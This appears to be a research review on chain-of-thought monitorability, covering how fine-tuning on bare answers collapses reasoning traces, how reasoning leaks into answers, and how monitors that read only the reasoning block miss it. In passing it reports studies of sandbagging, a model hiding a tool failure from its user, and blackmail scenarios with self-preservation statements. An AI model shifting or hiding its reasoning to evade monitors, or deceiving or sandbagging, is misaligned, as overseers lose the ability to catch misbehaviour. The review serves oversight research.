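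Fu and colleagues prove that the adjusted rate is only an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the hint caused, and they derive a lower bound. If the monitor in this example flags 60% of the hinted answers, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 85%. The choice of bound can change the result when comparing models. In one of their tests, a score based on the upper bound rose by about 12 points after training, while the score based on the lower bound fell by about 6.

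Random variation can also look like a loss of monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on which monitorability appeared to fall during RL. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the score was tracking chance errors that looked like sandbagging. The OpenAI team now uses some samples to decide whether a hint or other change had a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score.

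There is some evidence that g-mean² can detect stub reasoning. Guan and colleagues used RL to train a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, rewarding it for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its g-mean² score dropped sharply, mostly because the traces became much shorter. The score kept falling after their length had stabilised, as some traces shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". This doesn't show that SFT on stubs would have the same effect, but g-mean² would probably detect it if it did.

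The measure can also help locate reasoning that has moved. Guan and colleagues run monitors that are given only the trace, only the actions and answers, or everything. If training lowers the trace-only monitor's score but not the score of the monitor given everything, the incriminating text may now be outside the reasoning block.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower CoT monitorability than in earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations. This means the traces contain less incriminating information, but one can't tell why from the score alone.

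### Why reliance and monitorability can disagree

A model can be easy to monitor even if its answer doesn't depend on the trace. The earlier model that copied 180 from an answer key would score low on Necessity, but a monitor would easily catch the copying if the trace mentioned the key. A monitor can also fill in some gaps in a trace. In an example from Guan and colleagues' 2026 post, a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication, and a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the trace.

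An answer can also depend on a trace that is useless to the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that can't read French. Such a trace could have a Necessity close to 1 while g-mean² is no better than chance.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, describe a subtler case in which the trace is readable and affects the answer but omits the important fact. They gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 40 traces that led to the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the beginning of each trace. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The hint had affected the answer by influencing many small steps in the reasoning.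 A reliance test would rate these traces highly, but a monitor looking for the hint would not find it.

Some misbehaviour needs no reasoning. In one of Guan and colleagues' environments, the model's tools fail, and the model misbehaves if it tells the user that the job is done or hides the failure. This was the only environment of its type where they found misbehaviour that their monitors could not detect from the trace, probably because a simple lie requires no reasoning.

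OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a model's ability to do a task without a trace as a proxy for monitorability, while calling it imperfect. A model with that ability can leave its reasoning out of the trace, but it may not do so. Statistical measures such as the mutual information between trace and output, which captures how much one reveals about the other, also don't establish whether the reasoning produces the answer, because two things can predict each other without one causing the other.

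### When the edited text is unfamiliar to the model

A more basic objection to all the edits is that they make a model continue from text it might never have written, so its reaction may reflect the strangeness of the text rather than how it normally uses its reasoning.

Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into the trace. Sentences written by people, by other models or by the same model in other contexts had almost no effect on how often the model took these actions. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some of the inserted ideas eliminated the behaviour entirely. The model had often ignored or quickly overwritten the sentences that came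 from elsewhere. It could treat a planted arithmetic error the same way, and the test would then understate how much the model relies on its trace.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea stayed out. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. This suggests that a model can state a motive prominently without that motive driving its decision. Planning sentences were harder to eliminate, and removing them had a larger effect.

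Removing the whole trace can make a model appear to need its reasoning more than it does. A reasoning model that has rarely seen an empty reasoning block may perform badly after one because the format is unfamiliar, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can inflate their scores for dependence on reasoning.

This is a particular problem for models trained on empty blocks, because the training makes the test condition familiar. Suppose that before training, the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the trace and 0.10 without it, and that training raises the probability without the trace to 0.60. Necessity then drops from 0.91 to 0.66. The model may have learned to work out answers directly, or it may just have become used to the format.

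Training a second copy of the model on empty blocks with questions from an unrelated subject could separate these explanations. This copy would get the same practice with the format but none with the tested questions. If its Necessity score fell just as far, familiarity with the format would be the more likely explanation.

Training on empty blocks can also make full traces unfamiliar to the model. If the model now nearly always leaves its reasoning block empty, p and p₀ are almost the same, and Necessity is close to zero by construction. A tester should therefore first check the structural validity rate, the share of responses with a proper, non-empty reasoning block. If the rate is very low, the tester has to prompt the model to reason or supply a trace from before the training, and either choice moves the test away from the model's usual behaviour.

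For models that still write traces, resampling offers a better version of the mistake test because the model writes the whole trace, including the mistake. The tester collects many traces for the same question, picks those with an error, such as 280 for the price of six tickets, and checks whether the answer follows the error. This requires many samples, though, and natural errors may be too rare to use on easy questions, where a model is most likely to bypass its reasoning.

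## Does training on bare answers make a model stop writing its reasoning?

Fine-tuning on bare answers can make a model stop writing reasoning traces almost completely, at least on questions like those in the training data. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse and provide the most detailed evidence for it. The size of the effect depends on the model and on how the training examples represent the missing reasoning.

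### The experiment

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B, on the chemistry questions described earlier. They used LoRA, made three passes through the data and ran each set-up with two random seeds. The answers include explanations but no reasoning block. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) produced them for *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* by sampling up to eight responses per question from GPT-4o and keeping one that reached the correct option.

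Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K, and 256 Python problems from EvalPlus. They sorted the traces into four types:

- A valid trace is complete, has some content, and can be separated from the answer by software.
- An empty trace is a reasoning block that opens and closes with nothing inside.
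- A missing trace means that the software finds no reasoning block at all.
- A truncated trace starts but never reaches its closing marker.

A trace counts as valid even if its reasoning is wrong or has no effect on the answer. The researchers also report accuracy over all responses and over only those with a valid trace. If 60 of 100 responses have valid traces and 57 of those 60 are correct, accuracy when valid is 95%, regardless of how many of the other 40 are correct. Reporting both figures helps distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has stopped reasoning.

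### What happened to the traces

The table gives the results before training and at the last test, as percentages. Each figure is uncertain by up to about 7 percentage points.

| Model | Training format | Chemistry: valid traces | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: valid traces | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 73 | 29 | 98 | 95 |
| | Empty block (default) | 0 | 54 | 60 | 80 |
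| | No block | 0 | 52 | 96 | 96 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 84 | 24 | 100 | 97 |
| | Empty block | 62 | 23 | 80 | 75 |
| | No block (default) | 59 | 20 | 45 | 41 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 57 | 32 | 94 | 86 |
| | Empty block | 71 | 43 | 100 | 70 |
| | No block (default) | 0 | 55 | 59 | 70 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 73 | 34 | 100 | 95 |
| | Empty block | 0 | 51 | 100 | 93 |
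| | No block (default) | 0 | 54 | 99 | 92 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces in both formats. Every chemistry response had an empty block after training on empty blocks, and none did after training without blocks. In Qwen3-8B's default format, the share of valid traces fell quickly, to about 10% by step 400, after about 1,600 examples, and to zero by step 700, soon after the end of the first pass.

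Meanwhile accuracy rose to between 51% and 54%, so a developer who looked only at chemistry scores would think the training had gone well. Part of the rise came from the models finishing their responses. Before training, 27% of the chemistry responses from each of these two models had their reasoning cut off and were marked wrong. Even when Qwen3-8B finished its reasoning, it was right only 40% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose by skipping the trace.

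The effect doesn't seem limited to one set-up. Lower learning rates delayed the loss of reasoning but also made the models learn less chemistry. Qwen3-14B also lost its reasoning traces on chemistry, in a single run. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code instead removed its traces most clearly in the subject it was trained on.

*Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) found that OpenThinker, Apriel and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost their reasoning in every setting. Olmo 3 lost some of its reasoning only when the learning rate was high enough to change the weights more than ten times as much as in the main experiments, and it still reasoned in about 86% of responses. The table above looks less reassuring, but the two results may be compatible. Nearly all of Olmo-3-7B's invalid traces in the chemistry study were truncated, so a measure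 that counted any started trace as reasoning would have shown almost no loss.

### Why the format matters

On GSM8K, a model's default format was the worse choice for three of the four models and made no real difference for Nemotron-7B. Twist and colleagues don't establish why, but the models' earlier habits suggest some explanations.

Qwen3-8B already wrote empty blocks in its no-think mode. Training on empty blocks without the no-think flag may have made this the default, and the behaviour could then spread easily to mathematics. Examples with no block at all look unlike Qwen3's earlier training, so the model may have associated them more narrowly with chemistry.

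Llama-R1-8B already left out the reasoning block in 43% of its chemistry responses before training, and examples without blocks would reinforce that. Examples with empty blocks at least train it to open one. After training on them, it usually filled the block, and its share of valid chemistry traces rose from 57% to 71%. It closed the block immediately in only about 15% of its chemistry responses, although by the earlier argument from the training loss, such examples should teach a model to do exactly that.

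Olmo-3-7B's template adds the opening reasoning marker, so every response starts inside a reasoning block. A model that has learned to begin with its answer would write the answer inside the block and might never close it. ThinkPack, the software that Twist wrote for this analysis, classifies such a response as truncated. On GSM8K, 55% of Olmo-3-7B's responses were truncated after training without reasoning blocks, although almost none had reached the length limit. Some of these responses may contain complete solutions inside the unclosed block.

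Olmo-3-7B had valid traces in 45% of these mathematics responses and answered 92% of those correctly, which accounts for its entire 41% accuracy. The truncated responses therefore earned no credit, even if they contained correct solutions. The fall from 97% to 41% may thus overstate how much mathematical ability the model lost, and a monitor could still read the text in the unclosed blocks. On chemistry, by contrast, nearly all of the truncated responses reached the length limit of about 32,000 tokens.

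### Does the loss spread to other subjects?

Nemotron-7B lost all its reasoning traces on chemistry but kept nearly all of its traces on GSM8K, so a standard mathematics test would not have revealed the loss. On the Python problems, the share of valid traces stayed at 88% or above in all but one case. The exception was Llama-R1-8B trained without blocks, where the share fell from 91% to 69%.

Qwen3-8B in its default format is the clearest case of spread. On GSM8K, 60% of its responses had valid traces. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% on the responses with valid traces. Twist and colleagues infer that the model had become less likely to reason, rather than worse at reasoning.

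By the published figures, about 60 of every 100 responses had valid traces, 22 had empty ones and 18 had truncated ones. About 59 correct answers came from the valid group and about 20 from the other two. If truncated responses received no credit here either, about 20 of the 22 responses with empty traces were correct. In that case, skipping the reasoning block reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy very little, and most of the drop came from traces that it started but didn't finish.

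The 98% also covers only the questions on which the model still reasoned, and those may have been easier. There is some evidence that the questions matter. At the end of one run, 152 responses had both a valid trace and a correct answer, and about 147 of those questions had also met both conditions 400 steps earlier. But the learning rate had by then fallen to roughly a tenth of its peak, so the model was barely changing and some stability would be expected.

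Selection can't have raised the score much, because Qwen3-8B was already right 97% of the time when it reasoned before training. The difference is two or three questions. But the 98% is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was undamaged, since a test this easy might not reveal moderate damage. In a small audit, GPT-5-mini graded 94% of valid traces as correct before training and 92% afterwards, but the audit also covered only traces that the model still wrote.

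A better test would be to start the reasoning trace for the model on the questions where it had stopped reasoning, for example with "Let me break this down step by step." ThinkPack has a function for this. If Qwen3-8B still solved those problems through a full trace, that would mean it could still reason about them but no longer started to on its own.

After training on empty blocks, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. Its reasoning had become less reliable, which the rate of valid traces didn't show.

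### Masking the empty block

The simplest remedy is to leave the empty block out of the loss, as the ms-swift guide recommends. Twist and colleagues tried masking only the empty block, and also tried masking the question with it so that the loss covered only the answer. They didn't test the guide's alternative of adding a no-think flag to each question.

The next table shows the percentage of valid traces at the end of training. The last column is for training on traces that another model wrote.

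| Model | Test | Empty block, no mask | Block masked | Loss on answer only | Added traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 0 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| | GSM8K | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 62 | 62 | 71 | 24 |
| | GSM8K | 80 | 69 | 53 | 22 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 71 | 62 | 54 | 98 |
| | GSM8K | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 0 | 75 | 82 | 98 |
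| | GSM8K | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Masking worked for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, as expected from the loss argument. It raised the number of valid chemistry traces from zero to at least the level before training.

The benefit for the other two models is doubtful. Twist and colleagues note that masking avoided the complete collapse that Llama-R1-8B suffered in its default format. However, the masked examples also included an empty reasoning block, which the default format lacked, so that comparison changes two things at once. Compared with unmasked training in the same format, masking left Llama-R1-8B with fewer valid chemistry traces and Olmo-3-7B with fewer valid GSM8K traces. For these models, most of the gain over the default seems to have come from including the block. Training on empty blocks had not made them skip their reasoning, so masking had little to prevent.

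Masking also lowered accuracy on chemistry, where Qwen3-8B scored 43% to 45% with a mask and 54% when it stopped reasoning altogether. Almost all of the gap came from responses with truncated traces. When the masked models finished their reasoning, they were right 53% to 54% of the time, about as often as the model that didn't reason. A longer limit or better stopping behaviour might therefore close the gap. But a team that chose between these models on accuracy alone would pick the one with no traces, which would also be cheaper to run.

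### Adding reasoning to the data

Three of the models kept writing their reasoning best when trained on GPT-5-mini's traces, and 98% to 99% of their chemistry traces were valid. Chemistry accuracy was 51% for Qwen3-8B, 55% for Llama-R1-8B and 45% for Nemotron-7B. GPT-5-mini saw the answers before it wrote the traces, so it is unclear from these results whether the models learned to work out answers or to justify them.

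Training on the same traces failed for Olmo-3-7B. The share of its traces that were valid fell to 24% on chemistry and 22% on GSM8K, lower than after training with no traces. The training examples contained closing markers, but on GSM8K the model usually stopped before closing the block, and it never reached the length limit. Twist and colleagues suggest that the new SFT conflicted with Olmo's earlier RL, but they haven't tested this. Much of the decline came late in training. When chemistry accuracy peaked, 63% of the GSM8K traces were still valid, so stopping earlier would have helped.

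Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with a different method, self-distillation, on the same family of models. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers had no reasoning traces. Ordinary SFT reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Their method raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens.

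Self-distillation uses the model in two roles. As the student, it is given only the question and writes its own response. As the teacher, it is also given the example answer, and training moves the student's word choices towards those the teacher would make. The student never has to reproduce the example's format, so it isn't directly rewarded for leaving out its reasoning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary SFT.

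Because the teacher knows the answer, self-distillation may also teach some habits of post-hoc reasoning. Students sometimes opened with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Masking the first few tokens removed those phrases. It might not remove subtler traces of what the teacher knew, such as a step that looks obvious only to someone who has seen the solution, and response length wouldn't reveal them.

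### Training on answers that explain nothing

The chemistry answers contained explanations, so a response can include readable reasoning even when its reasoning block is empty. Qwen3-8B may also have shown its working in the many GSM8K answers it got right after an empty block. *GRADE* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating AI tutors, reports that after LoRA fine-tuning, one model left its reasoning block empty and wrote out mathematical solutions in the answer.

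Li and Debnath (2026), in *Preserving the trace*, come closer to testing truly bare answers. Both work at Crusoe, a cloud company that sells the service they used to generate traces for some of their experiments. They fine-tuned three models on 900 GSM8K problems without reasoning, and valid traces fell to zero in all three:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy before | GSM8K accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96.5% | 34.5% |
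| Gemma-4-31B | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.5% | 31.7% |

The loss of reasoning would be hard to overlook here. But when Li and Debnath trained the models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, Qwen3-4B-Thinking again stopped reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 93%. Falling accuracy can therefore alert a developer only when the task requires written reasoning, and many business tasks probably don't.

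Their masking results are also much worse than those of Twist and colleagues. With the empty block masked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote no valid traces on GSM8K and scored 33%. On the bank messages, masking repaired the structure almost completely, with 99.4% of traces valid. But almost all of those traces only stated the category that the model then repeated as its answer, so a monitor would have learned nothing from them.

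Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The chemistry answers included explanations, which may have kept the model working through problems. Li and Debnath used a learning rate ten times higher than the chemistry study's, and the chemistry study found that higher rates speed up the loss of reasoning. Neither study varied both factors, so it isn't clear which matters more.

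Li and Debnath got much better results when they combined the mask with a penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote valid traces for 99% of GSM8K problems and scored 96%. With the same recipe, only 30% of Gemma-4-31B's traces stayed valid, because its template leaves out the block and the mask had nothing to cover. Developers can check which case applies before training by applying the template to one training example and looking for the block.

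The masked models in the chemistry study probably weren't just restating their answers. Qwen3-8B left 16% to 18% of its chemistry traces unfinished after masked training, which suggests it was still writing at length. But Twist and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers causally depended on their traces, so the models that kept writing traces could still have learned to answer without using them.

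## Where does the reasoning go when its block is left empty?

Qwen3-8B may have done its working in the answer when it solved school mathematics problems after an empty block. Studies of no-think mode suggest that models often do this, at least on hard mathematics. Those results apply to Twist and colleagues' models only by analogy, because these models had learned to produce the empty block themselves, whereas in no-think mode the chat template inserts it.

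### Working that appears in the answer

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. It scored 63% in thinking mode, with an average of 11,394 tokens, and 24% in no-think mode, where it still wrote 4,062 tokens on average. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so nearly all of that text must be working or explanation. In one printed example, the model works through a geometry problem step by step, writes "Wait — this is not correct", and ends with the wrong number. Qwen3 learned in training to answer after an empty thinking block, but leaving the block empty doesn't limit what the answer can contain.

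For comparison, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. They describe it as answering without reasoning because it averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME24 and never wrote words such as "wait" or "hmm". That description seems too generous, since stating only a numerical answer would take far fewer tokens, and the prompt in their printed example asks the model to reason step by step. Some of what they call leaked reasoning is therefore probably an ordinary worked solution that the prompt requested. The difference hardly matters for a monitor that reads only the reasoning block, because it misses the working either way.

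Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge responses from three Qwen3 models on three tests. The judge found reasoning in the visible answer in 92% to 100% of no-think responses. Counting words like "wait" would have missed most of this reasoning. Such words occurred only 24 times in total in Qwen3-8B's AIME24 responses, yet the judge found reasoning in 98% of those responses.

### A causal test of the gains from no-think training

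Some developers train hybrid models further in no-think mode, hoping for better answers without long reasoning. Accuracy usually rises, but the model may have gone back to reasoning as it does in thinking mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) tried to measure how much of the gain depends on this reasoning.

They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in no-think mode with three methods: RL, SFT and a form of self-distillation. Their SFT examples were long reasoning traces, so the model practised writing a trace where the answer should be. They tested each model on 120 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The audit had four steps:

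1. Run the original model in both modes and record its activations at layer 20. Subtracting the no-think average from the thinking average gives a direction, v, that points from one state to the other.
2. Measure how far training moved the model's no-think activations along v. On this scale, 0 is the original no-think state and 1 is the original thinking state.
3. Add a multiple of v to the original model's activations at every token it generates in no-think mode, without changing its weights. If moving towards the thinking state is enough to produce the gain, accuracy should rise.
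4. Subtract from the trained model's activations the movement along v that training added. If the gain depends on that movement, accuracy should fall.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, using its best RL checkpoint (a saved version of the model from a point in training).

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no-think mode | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| Original, no-think mode, steered towards thinking | 45.1% | 14,587 |
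| After RL, no-think mode | 47.2% | 9,293 |
| After RL, no-think mode, steered back | 34.9% | 6,991 |
| Original, thinking mode | 55.7% | 17,782 |

Training raised accuracy by 29.4 percentage points, and steering back removed 12.3 of them. The share of the gain that depended on the direction was therefore

(47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) ≈ 42%

Across the nine checkpoints that had both become more accurate and moved clearly towards the thinking state, the share ranged from 42% to 79%. It was about half for RL and about 60% for SFT, and a self-distilled model had the highest. Steering the original models forward, without any training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the best checkpoint's gain.

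Steering could also lower accuracy by disrupting the model, so Liu and Honavar repeated the subtraction along a random direction and along one pointing towards the tidy solution a model writes after it finishes thinking. Neither changed accuracy much. For the Qwen models this is weak evidence, because training had hardly moved them along those directions and there was almost nothing to subtract. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, the movement towards the tidy solution was about half as large as the movement along v, and removing it still didn't reduce accuracy.

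Steering back did some damage by making models repeat themselves more. Liu and Honavar report that 91% of the accuracy loss remains when only responses that ended normally are counted. But the accuracies in that check suggest it covers only the best checkpoint of each model, where repetition was rare. In the self-distilled model with the 79% share, repetitive responses rose from 5% to 28%, so I would put less weight on the top of the range.

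The percentages also don't measure how much of the gain came from written reasoning. Steering changed both the activations and the length of the text, and Liu and Honavar didn't delete or alter the text to separate the two effects. After steering back, the trained Qwen3-8B still wrote about 2,700 tokens more than the original, so some of the remaining gain may have come from written reasoning too. Some evidence suggests that the text itself matters. When they fed the steered responses to the original model without steering it, its activations still moved towards the thinking state.

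SFT moved the Qwen models about twice as far along v as RL did at similar accuracy, and had done so by the first checkpoint, after roughly 800 examples. This fits the earlier argument that the training loss rewards reasoning outside the block when the examples leave the block empty and put the working after it.

### Why rewarding correct answers has this effect

RL doesn't supply any example text, so the model has to start reasoning again on its own. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in no-think mode with a reward that depended only on the final answer. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases that signal checking or doubt rose from 1.3 to 13 per response.

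Zhu and colleagues used the original model's probabilities to score how closely each of the model's attempts at a question resembled thinking-mode text. Correct attempts resembled it slightly more than wrong attempts at the same question. A single simulated training step moved the model slightly towards its thinking state. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the attempts, the step moved the model slightly away from that state. So rewarding correct answers can be enough to bring reasoning into the answer, even if nobody rewards the reasoning itself.

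The model stays in no-think mode partly because a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, attend to the empty block. Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of heads that attended most to the block from attending to it. This moved the original Qwen3-8B's activations 78% of the way to the thinking state, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. One head in that 5% could alone reproduce 44% of the shift that RL had caused. RL therefore seems to weaken the effect of the empty block, which remains in the prompt.

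To test how much of the gain depended on this shift, Zhu and colleagues replaced part of the trained model's activations with the original model's during text generation. In almost every layer, they replaced eight dimensions chosen to separate the two modes. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain, and responses shrank from about 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing the eight dimensions along which activations varied most removed 22% of the gain. These shares are rough because each condition had 180 responses.

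Replacing a single direction also removed only 22%, whereas Liu and Honavar's single direction accounted for 42% to 52% of the gain in their RL models. Liu and Honavar found their direction by comparing the different texts a model writes in each mode, while Zhu and colleagues compared the same text after two different prompts. The share therefore varies with the definition of the thinking state, but both studies find that a substantial part of the gain depends on that state.

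Zhu and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of RL by multiplying the change it made to the weights. When they tripled the change, 51% of responses contained a marker closing a reasoning block that the model had never opened. Across all the exaggerated versions, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. A stray closing marker is easy to search for, but the RL-trained model without this exaggeration never wrote one in their tests, and its reasoning looked like part of the answer.

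### Attempts to keep the modes apart

Better training can reduce how much reasoning a model writes in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues recommend more data, a larger share of no-think examples, and a first phase of training on reasoning alone. With 140,000 examples and two phases, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B wrote 586 tokens per no-think answer on the mathematics test MATH500, down from 1,086, with no loss of accuracy. On a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, however, the same change halved the length and cut accuracy from 81% to 61%. The two recipes also used different amounts of data, but the drop suggests the missing text had helped the model reach its answers.

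A more drastic approach is to change the network. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer two copies of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A control token in the prompt selects one copy for thinking mode or the other for no-think mode, while both modes share the attention heads. On AIME24 in no-think mode, this design averaged 0.35 reflection words per answer, compared with 6.01 for an ordinary Qwen3-4B model trained on the same data. Average length was 4,101 tokens instead of 8,665, and accuracy was 45% instead of 35%.

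This no-think mode is cleaner, but 4,101 tokens is still long for a response whose answer is a whole number. The low count of reflection words may not mean that the model reasons less. Wang and colleagues had removed every no-think training example that contained such words, so the model may have learned to reason without them. The released Qwen3-4B used even fewer, 0.17 per answer, while averaging 12,506 tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the shared attention, which is plausible because Zhu and colleagues traced the mode signal to attention heads.

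Some RL methods reward a correct answer more when the thinking block is empty than when it contains a trace. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* reports that under one such method, AutoThink, the model received the higher reward while still reasoning in its answers. Its "non-thinking" responses on AIME24 averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 in thinking mode. Developers can penalise long answers directly to discourage this.

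The proposed remedy sets a separate length limit for each question, at twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after a full trace. A correct no-think answer within the limit earns 2 points, and any no-think answer over it loses 2. This kept disguised thinking below 10% of no-think responses on every test. It also directly rewards the model for omitting its working from the answer.

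### What this means for a monitor

None of these studies measured how well a monitor performs, and almost all of their tests used mathematics and science questions rather than situations where a model could misbehave. Any conclusions about oversight are therefore inferences.

The first is that a monitor that reads only the reasoning block will miss reasoning that has moved to the answer. The definitions in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) make this precise. Let Y be the behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a test. The best possible monitor that sees the prompt X and the trace Z, but not the output O, estimates

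P(Y | X, Z) = Σ_O P(O | X, Z) × P(Y | X, O)

If Z is always blank, the estimate is the same for every response to a given prompt. The monitor might correctly estimate that the model cheats on 30% of its attempts at this task, but it can't identify which attempts. A monitor that also reads O can use any reasoning that appears there.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and checked where they acknowledged being influenced. A monitor reading only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the models acknowledged a hint in the trace. In 0.5% of cases, the models mentioned the hint only in the answer, so reading the answer as well as the trace would have added almost nothing. Developers who studied only thinking mode might therefore have good reason to overlook the answer, but in no-think mode a monitor has only the answer to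 read.

The second inference is that reasoning in the answer is exposed to whatever reward or rating the answer receives, though rewards on outputs may also affect reasoning inside the block. Users and graders tend to prefer tidy answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and treat visible deliberation in the final answer as a fault, including drafts, self-corrections and thinking markers but not concise explanations. They trained a reward model to detect this and three other faults, including repetition and contradiction, and used it to penalise two image-and-text models during RL. In no-think mode, the share of responses with at least one fault was 13 to 14 percentage points lower than with RL that rewarded only correctness, and accuracy changed by less than one point.

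That figure combines all four faults, so it doesn't show how much deliberation disappeared. But drafts and self-corrections might show that a model had used a leaked answer or considered a shortcut. Since accuracy hardly changed, the models either didn't need the text they dropped or wrote it more tidily. Such a penalty could therefore remove evidence from the answer without changing the behaviour that the evidence would have revealed.

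Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read different parts of a response. Researchers could test both inferences by running that comparison before and after no-think training, on tasks where they know whether the model cheated. If the training penalised visible deliberation and even the monitor that read the full response did worse afterwards, the penalty would be the likely cause.

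## When the reasoning survives, does the answer still depend on it?

A model may still write full reasoning traces after fine-tuning, but its answers may no longer depend on them. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports the earliest direct test of this, on chat models that are now well out of date.

### An early test on chat models

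Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions (MedQA), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K). The medical and commonsense examples contained only answers, without reasoning. The GSM8K examples kept their worked steps, because training on the answers alone had not improved accuracy.

They then told each model to reason step by step and applied three of Lanham and colleagues' edits to the traces: cutting them short, paraphrasing them, and replacing part of them with filler. They measured how often the answer stayed the same.

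Faithfulness fell on average across four test sets, though the paper gives no single figure. The change varied widely between models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 barely changed. The clearest decline was in Llama after training on MedQA or CosmosQA, when its answers more often stayed the same after its reasoning was cut short or replaced with filler. This happened with LoRA adapters of three different sizes.

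The Llama result has more than one possible explanation. In one printed example, the fine-tuned model had to diagnose a painful eye, and it repeated nearly the same remark, that pain or blurry vision is serious, in step after step. Cutting such a trace short removes nothing useful, so part of the decline may come from worse traces rather than from the model ignoring good ones. Training on MedQA and CosmosQA also made Llama's answers change more often, on average, when its trace was paraphrased. Lobo and colleagues count this as a further loss of faithfulness, since wording shouldn't matter, but if the model ignored its trace, rewording it wouldn't change the answer.

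The measure can also mislead. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, point out that a model biased towards certain answer choices will keep its answer however the trace is changed. When they corrected a similar measure for this bias, smaller models looked much less unfaithful. The corrected measure also rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so it may partly measure ability. Lobo and colleagues did not correct for this bias, and fine-tuning often reduced Llama's accuracy with reasoning.

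Llama's traces seemed more faithful after training on GSM8K than after training on the other two datasets. The worked steps in GSM8K may explain this, but its examples also covered a different subject, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

These results apply only loosely to today's reasoning models, because the three chat models reasoned in response to a prompt and had no separate reasoning block that fine-tuning could leave empty. GPT-4's stability isn't very reassuring either, because outside mathematics its answers rarely depended on its later reasoning steps even before fine-tuning.

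### A reasoning model trained on bare decisions

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides a closer modern test. Its model reads the start of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the decision alone, then tested it with and without reasoning using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both decisions.

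| Qwen3-8B | Mode | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No-think | 0.096 | 99% | 3% |
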